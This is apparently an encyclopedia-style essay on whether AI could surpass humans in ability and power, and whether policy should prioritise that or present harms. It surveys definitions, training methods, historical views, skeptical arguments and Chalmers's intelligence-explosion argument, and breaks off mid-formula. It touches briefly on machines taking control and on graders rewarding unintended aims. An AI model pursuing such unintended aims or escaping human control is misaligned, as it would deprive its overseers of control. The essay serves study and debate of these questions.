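# Whether AI could overtake humans, and whether policy should attend to that or to present-day AI

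## What the question means

Humans are the most capable general problem-solvers on Earth, and they decide what happens to it. Together, these two facts can be called human supremacy. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led many researchers to think that one or both could stop being true. Others think this is impossible, or too distant to plan for, and want governments to deal with the damage AI already does, such as fraud, surveillance and lost jobs.

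Arguments on the subject often mix up three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The question of ability is whether machines can surpass humans at thinking in general, not only at chess. The question of power is whether such machines would end up in charge. The question of priority is what lawmakers should work on now.

AI could conceivably surpass humans in ability without gaining power over them, or gain power without surpassing them in general ability. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, expects machines to become superintelligent by degrees. He thinks the dangers are manageable because countermeasures will develop along the way. A program could also hold power with less general ability than any army recruit. For example, an army might let it decide when to fire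 on incoming aircraft, and therefore who dies, because it reacts in milliseconds.

Whether policy should prioritise superintelligence is a separate question from whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Someone may think it both possible and dangerous and still want parliament to spend this year on fraud, because superintelligence looks fifty years off or because nobody can yet say what a useful law about it would contain. Conversely, a minister who gives superintelligence one chance in twenty may prepare for it anyway, much as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down.

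Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that whether human-level AI would transform society at all is a separate question from whether the transformation would help or harm, and that it comes first. Public debate tends to skip this first question for the more dramatic argument about extinction.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as able as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, set the threshold at the median human. Fisher and Severini use the term more loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. By the looser definition, one could argue that AGI has already arrived, whereas Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but still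 not general enough. The first AGI will therefore, as they point out, be far above human level on many tasks, so "human-level" describes its weaker abilities.

Superintelligence (or ASI, artificial superintelligence) lies well beyond that. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that far exceeds human thinking in almost every field people care about. His definition doesn't specify which humans, or what tools they have. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. That is a few hundred thousand person-years of skilled work, and the machine should also finish at least ten times faster than they would.

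The definition limits humans to the technology of 2010 because humans become more capable as their tools improve, so a bar set by "what humans can do" would keep rising. At the extreme, a group of humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. People with only 2010 technology could not do this within ten years. Genewein and colleagues also consider another test, which counts a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They set this test aside, partly because the bar might be much higher.

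AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, meet neither Bostrom's definition nor the stricter 2026 one, because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that clearly outdid every individual scientist, lawyer and engineer would presumably meet Bostrom's definition but might well fail the 2026 one. So a good argument that machines will never outdo an entire research field does not rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Genewein and colleagues base their terms loosely on a formal measure of intelligence, and they insist that even an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Neither definition mentions the system's goals or who controls it, so a system that does exactly what its owners ask can still be a superintelligence.

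### How developers make current systems

Most of the systems in dispute today are large language models or are built around one. Such a model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the function computes.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, a program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in grammar or chemistry, but patterns of both end up in the weights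 because they help with prediction.

A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions well and finish jobs, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. What the grader rewards can differ from what the developers wanted. This difference is the source of much of the worry about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend.

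Extra computation can also help after training, when a model answers a question. Many current models write out long working before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and perhaps starting again. Developers can let this run longer, or have the model produce many answers and keep the best one. None of this changes the model's weights, so how able a model looks depends partly on how much computation its user is willing to pay for.

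An agent is a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The loop continues until the job is finished or somebody stops it. Agents matter more than chatbots to the question of power because their output can change files, accounts and machines without a person in between. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents may also relieve a shortage of good training text, because developers can train on data that the systems generate by acting in simulations and in the world.

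### From Turing to the split of 2023

The idea that machines might displace humans from their dominant position is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* raised it in 1872, and the first computer scientists took it up again. Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by typed conversation and discussed objections to the idea that machines could think. One of these, the "Heads in the Sand" objection, holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we had better hope that machines cannot think. Turing did not consider this worth refuting and recommended consolation instead. He thought it appealed to people because, if humans are necessarily superior to everything else, there is "no danger of [Man] losing his commanding position".

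On 15 May 1951 Turing discussed the subject on BBC radio, in a series of talks by five British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that the speakers repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was not leading to the "electronic brains" described in newspapers. Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, said that a computer carries out its instructions blindly. Turing was the exception, and defended calling computers brains. He said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. In this scenario, machines surpass humans in ability but humans keep control. In another talk from about the same time, Turing went further and told listeners to expect the machines to "take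 control" sooner or later, as Butler's novel had imagined.

The mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake humans. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether humans would keep power depends on that condition, and Good's argument for the explosion does not show that it would hold.

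Good nevertheless favoured building such a machine, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Good's guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well, since current models are artificial neural networks. His forecast that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, was wrong.

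The argument became a public quarrel in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of large language models, but the paper's authors criticised the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, is quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

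On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, so the organisers at least did not present the two concerns as rivals. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attributed the warning to the scientists and experts who had built the technology. Fisher and Severini object that this passed over deep divisions among experts, including over whether AGI will transform society at all.

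### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out what such divisions consist of. They took episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, except two that were unavailable. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently broke each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, settled the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of control over humanity's future) with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicts within each pair. A conflict counted as a root if it did not follow from another conflict between the same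 two arguments.

Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk, forecasts 26%, current facts 19%, and values 11%. By contrast, 39% of the speakers' premises were about current facts and only 11% were forecasts. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence cannot be guaranteed, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. On jobs, one of the present-day concerns, forecasts made up 48% of the root disagreements.

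These percentages are less precise than they look. They describe the guests of one podcast, which leans towards scientific and technological argument. Language models extracted the arguments and classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but deciding whether a conflict is fundamentally causal or factual takes more judgement than extracting an argument. The thousands of pairs also combine only 193 conclusions, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions, and still found an excess of causal and forecast disagreements.

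The method is most likely to miss values, because speakers left more than two-fifths of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. That reply applies to the dispute over how dangerous AI is but not to the question of priority, since their study matched optimists with pessimists on the same topic and never paired a guest worried about jobs with one worried about extinction.

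## The case that machines cannot match human intelligence

If machines cannot match humans in general intelligence, superintelligence is impossible and nobody needs to prepare for it. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that machines will never do so, or at least not within any period worth planning for. They accept that computers can beat people at chess and do much useful work, but hold that something about minds, or about learning from human behaviour, puts general intelligence out of reach.

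### Minds as complex systems

The most elaborate of these arguments is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), by Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Computers carry out algorithms, and on their account every algorithm implements a mathematical model. Engineering general intelligence would therefore require an adequate model of the system that produces it, which is the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this is a complex system, and that mathematics can capture such systems only in part and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will ever do what a human mind does, however fast the hardware.

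"Complex" has a technical sense here, and the weather and the stock market are the usual examples. Simon (2023), reviewing Landgrebe and Smith's book, lists seven features of a complex system. Its boundaries and parts change over time, different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several basic physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It depends on its context, it is chaotic (tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones), and it is non-ergodic, a term explained below. A jet engine, by contrast, is merely complicated, since engineers can write equations that predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith call such things logic systems.

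*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a critique of AI that makes predictions about people, also accepts the premise about modelling. It cites the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers for the view that nobody can properly model a complex system with anything simpler than the system itself. But it draws a narrower conclusion, that nobody can precisely predict what a particular person will do. That could be true even if machines became as intelligent as people, since people cannot precisely predict each other either.

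### Ergodicity and the gamble

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest the formal core of their argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. In symbols, let x be the starting state, T the rule that moves the system forward one step, and f the quantity of interest. Then, for almost every x,

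(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n → ∞

where E[f] is the average of f over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, one molecule followed for ages visits every part of the bottle equally, so its history gives the same picture as a snapshot of all the molecules. A process is non-ergodic if the long-run average along a single path does not exist or differs from E[f]. What an observer sees then depends on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

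Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps going wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 each should hold about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has 52 cents, because a few enormous winners account for nearly all of the average.

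The next step in the argument concerns machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error over the n examples available, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is now the model and ℓ measures the error of its output f(xᵢ) against the right answer yᵢ. The usual statistical guarantee that the error will stay low on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and the world people act in are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always meet some situations that its training distribution lacked, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error in use. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review of the book, gives the example of self-driving cars. Their collective behaviour might change the rules of the road, so that no amount of recorded traffic would prepare them for the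 traffic they create.

The gamble does not support that step. Its rules never change, so a program given the results of a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and correctly predict that the typical player goes broke. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems.

Non-ergodicity also does not by itself mean that the future stops resembling the past. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Averaged over both possibilities, heads come up half the time, but any single run settles near 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner can still be almost certain which coin it is after twenty tosses, and can predict well from then on. Shifting conditions do make machine learning harder, but they are a separate property, and anyone who thinks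 they prevent machines from matching human intelligence has to show that directly. The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible, whether for a machine or for a newly qualified doctor facing a new disease.

### Can physics or neural networks rescue the machine?

Some defenders of neural networks appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which dates from 1989. It shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, to within any margin of error throughout that region. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function from what people perceive to what they do, a large enough network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but deny that it helps, because it guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. It also covers only fixed functions on bounded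 regions, whereas they think real environments keep changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem cannot settle the matter, but what training can find is an empirical question, which also counts against any claim to have proved that machines cannot match human intelligence.

A deeper objection comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could obtain. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would trace only one path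 of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This last reply seems beside the point, because a living brain also traces only one path, and a simulation that did everything the brain does would be as intelligent as the brain, whatever it failed to predict.

The point about measurement is much stronger, but it concerns what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already objected that they show at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that they assert a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but still thinks someone may discover the missing mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that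 the human mind can create such mathematics, even with training methods that produce enormous models nobody wrote by hand. Their doubt is a forecast about future discoveries, which the theory of ergodicity does not establish.

Engineers may not need the mathematics anyway. Saba points out that a programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Ordinary computers run such programs, even though no general method can predict what they will do. Similarly, developers of large neural networks specify the training procedure and then have to investigate what the resulting weights do. A reviewer of the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggested that the argument from complexity might therefore show that nobody can guarantee AI is safe, rather than that AI is impossible, which would conflict with the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

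### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic rules out mechanical minds, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Kurt Gödel had proved the theorem in 1931. It sets a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply step by step. For any such system F that includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself, so F does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

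Lucas reasoned that any machine that does mathematics corresponds to some formal system F. He argued that the machine cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, G, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Since the same argument applies to every such machine, he concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computable, and that physics must contain some non-computable process that the brain uses. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not depend on such a process.

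Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To see that G itself is true, a human must know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but nobody knows how to do it for a system as large as everything a mathematician is disposed to believe, and mathematicians do sometimes believe things that turn out to contradict each other. Humans are not known to be consistent, so Lucas has not shown that they escape the limit. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's argument shows at most that if people are machines, they cannot find out which machines they are. People also seem to have Gödel sentences of their own. For example, Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everybody else can see that it is true.

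Turing responded to an earlier form of the objection in 1950. He remarked that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines. His remark also fits current AI, because a language model guesses, sometimes contradicts itself, and can assert G without proving it, as people assert many things. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that a machine could not prove some very unusual sentences. The machine could still outdo people at medicine or at most of mathematics, where AI systems have now solved problems that defeated human experts for decades. Some skeptics about AI also reject the argument. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) maintains that current kinds of neural network cannot become AGI at any scale, but devotes an appendix to arguing against the Gödelian case.

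### Embodied skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, began criticising AI research in the 1960s and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time mostly tried to write down facts and rules for a computer to apply. Dreyfus argued that human skill is different. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation and notices what matters in it because of years of bodily practice, without looking up rules about distances. Dreyfus also argued that any rule needs further rules for when to apply it, and that these would need rules in turn. In his view, people stop this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some things stand out as relevant before any reasoning starts. A computer has none of these, so he expected it to fail wherever common sense is needed.

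Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. Decades of work on hand-written rules for common sense produced systems that broke down outside narrow subjects, and many AI researchers later conceded the point. The specific expectations people drew from his work were less accurate. In 1965 he observed that chess programs still played poorly, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He maintained that he had only been describing the programs that existed at the time. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching millions of positions a second, a method very different from a grandmaster's.

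Neural networks are a harder case for Dreyfus because they learn skills from examples rather than stated rules, much as he said people do. He recognised this, but argued in the 1992 edition of his book that a network would generalise as humans do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they handle a great deal of everyday common sense, apparently because billions of people have written down so much of what they know. For many tasks, then, having a body seems to matter less than having access to what people with bodies have written about their experience.

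Landgrebe and Smith defend a later version of the argument. They hold that practical intelligence, which works below consciousness, dominates human behaviour, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Text is indeed a poor source of knowledge that people cannot put into words. But a robot can generate its own data by trying a movement and measuring the result, in simulation or in a workshop, much as a child learns to walk by trying. Running enough trials might cost too much, but that would not make the data impossible to produce.

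### The intractability of learning

A more recent argument grants that the mind is a computer and asks how hard it would be to build one by learning from human behaviour. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has unlimited access to perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is humanlike slightly more often than chance:

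Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of humanlike ones in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia need not succeed every time, as long as the chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

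Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can solve Dr Ingenia's problem in a feasible time. They start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. In this problem, one receives samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. If a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's problem existed, one could run it on the samples and test the program it produced on fresh ones. The first case would hold if the program beat chance, and the second if repeated attempts all failed. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

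van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in loose tests and goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not say that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. Their target is the claim that AGI is inevitable and near.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D changes meaning between the problem statement, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the contradiction would not arise. Guerzhoy points out that every step of the proof stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the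 photographs in ImageNet", an image collection that neural networks learned to label in 2012. The same proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar. A learning method designed for that structure can succeed even though no method could succeed on arbitrary data. To repair the proof, someone would have to define humanlike behaviour precisely and show that it contains the kind of pattern that defeats learning, such as the output of a cryptographic function. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because working memory holds so little, and notes that if they use pen and paper, the written steps could become training data.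 He acknowledges that none of this proves AGI is learnable, but the theorem as it stands concerns learning in general rather than learning from people.

Current systems also fit badly with the conclusion. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, while van Rooij and colleagues thought even "slightly better than chance" was unreachable at realistic scale. Success at any fixed length cannot refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, and text is only part of human behaviour, but this success is still some evidence that human behaviour is not the worst case.

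*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a short proof that an agent's lowest expected score over all possible mixes of a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because one possible mix consists of that task alone. An agent must therefore do well at every task in the set to count as generally intelligent on every mix. Humans would fail that test too if the set included multiplying twenty-digit numbers in their heads.

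### Outperforming a brain without copying it

A common objection to all these arguments is that a machine can outperform a brain without modeling one. The blog post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* argues that the kind of intelligence matters less than whether it can beat the human kind. Rapaport makes the point more carefully by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also follows the same internal procedure. AI needs at most simulation. Even then, it need not match any particular person, since human ability covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it.

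The objection works against any argument that requires a copy of the human brain, but Landgrebe and Smith have a second argument for their conclusion. The world is full of complex systems, and a generally intelligent machine would have to cope with them, however it worked internally. Deep Blue didn't have to, because the rules of chess are fixed.

Simon answers with a dilemma about the word "cope". Humans handle hurricanes and stock market crashes less well than they would with accurate models of them. If coping requires accurate models, humans cannot cope either, and their intelligence evidently does not depend on it. If rough and often mistaken models are enough, machines can have those, and computer models are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, had compared a machine's version of the mind to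 a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather, but a partial emulation can be enough to evacuate a coast in time.

Simon also distinguishes copying an individual from making another of the same kind. Meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly where a particular storm will come ashore, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes do. Similarly, if engineers could not reproduce a particular person's mind, people could not upload themselves to a computer, but engineers might still be able to build some other mind with human-level intelligence.

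Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains do not cope by using mathematical models. In their 2026 paper, they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and say that the human brain has this ability. This is their real disagreement with their critics. They agree that the brain is purely physical. If it can handle novelty without an adequate model of the world, then handling novelty does not require such a model, and they need another reason why a computer could not do it. "Without any preparation" also seems too generous to humans, who bring hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a lifetime of practice to each new situation and still often respond badly. In early 2020, for example, many governments misjudged a new virus despite the experience of earlier pandemics.

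### What evidence would count

Landgrebe and Smith write that audits that find flawed or leaked questions in AI benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general ability, but cannot show that no machine will ever have it. They would give weight to tests built from non-ergodic data that developers keep out of training, renew continually and cannot optimise for. They predict that machines will fail such tests because machines cannot cope with word sequences absent from their training material.

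Taken literally, the prediction that machines will fail in new situations has already proved wrong. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty pieces, while a large training set contains perhaps 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ pieces in total. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but almost any paragraph-long request is still new to the model that answers it. A fairer reading is that machines will fail in new kinds of situation, which is harder to test because there is no agreed way to tell when a situation is of a new kind. New machine proofs of long-open mathematical problems offer a partial test, since the answers cannot have been in the training data, though Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system and not a complex one.

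In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it requires a mathematical model of human dialogue and no such model can exist, though they did expect useful dialogue systems of a limited kind. In a 2026 paper, they describe language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right. Yet they also call these models very effective for software engineering if people review the output carefully, and turning a request in ordinary English into working software takes much more than syntax.

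They also doubt that anyone can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that developers won't end up optimising for. If they are right, a machine could pass every test without providing evidence against their view. The alternative is to watch machines at work. For instance, a machine could run a small business for several years, through new competitors, changes in the law and a recession, and its results could be compared with those of human managers.

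## The case that machine intelligence can go far beyond the human level

Machines might match human intelligence without exceeding it. Someone could accept that a computer will one day do whatever a brain does and still believe that human intelligence is close to the best possible, or that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves. Anyone who argues that machines can far surpass humans has to answer both beliefs. They also have to show that machines could reach higher levels of intelligence in practice, not just that such levels could exist.

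### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument about an intelligence explosion so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

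1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++, machine intelligence far beyond the human level. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step is conditional on the absence of "defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to create them.

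Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with an argument from brain emulation. The brain appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Most of the critics attack this premise. Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus deny that a conventional computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some non-computable physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers could use it too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine could copy all of a brain's behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence by behaviour, because a machine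 with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

A journal later published 26 responses, and Chalmers addressed the objections in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers allows until the end of this century for simulating cells and their connections, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings, though he admits that these are rough guesses. Selmer Bringsjord argued that human minds belong to a class of system more powerful than any ordinary computer. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this. If minds are ordinary computations, ordinary computation already covers everything from mice to Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near its upper limit.

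Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a better objection, though it applies only to the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers largely concedes the point and relies mainly on the argument from emulation.

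Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But developers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and machine learning is the method that has succeeded since 2010. A critic who rejects premise 2 has to say that humans are at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or that human ability to build minds happens to stop exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds both unlikely. Igor Aleksander came closest to the second position, arguing that designers would need a complete understanding of their own minds to build a better one. Developers now train large models without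 knowing in advance how the results will work, which counts against his argument.

Premise 3 is the weakest. It relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, because 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, because 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this objection. Chalmers replies that his argument stipulates a minimum gain per generation. It does, but that leaves open whether such a next generation will always exist. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, and regrets that none of the 26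 responses concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess ratings. On the standard Elo scale, a player 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves steadily in Elo, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow about tenfold each decade, and neither scale is the correct one. Chalmers had already noticed the problem, and he avoids it by not relying on a single measure of intelligence. His argument needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, perhaps programming, and whose improvement also improves other abilities, such as scientific reasoning. He leaves open the factual question of whether improving programming does improve the others.

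Other critics do not dispute the premises. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replies that such a measure would still capture something humans care about. Jesse Prinz thought a catastrophe would probably come first. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well. At that rate IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which Chalmers counts as AI+ at most.

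### A measure that does not mention humans

If intelligence is only a human standard, it is hard to say how far above humans anything could be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define it for any agent at all, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

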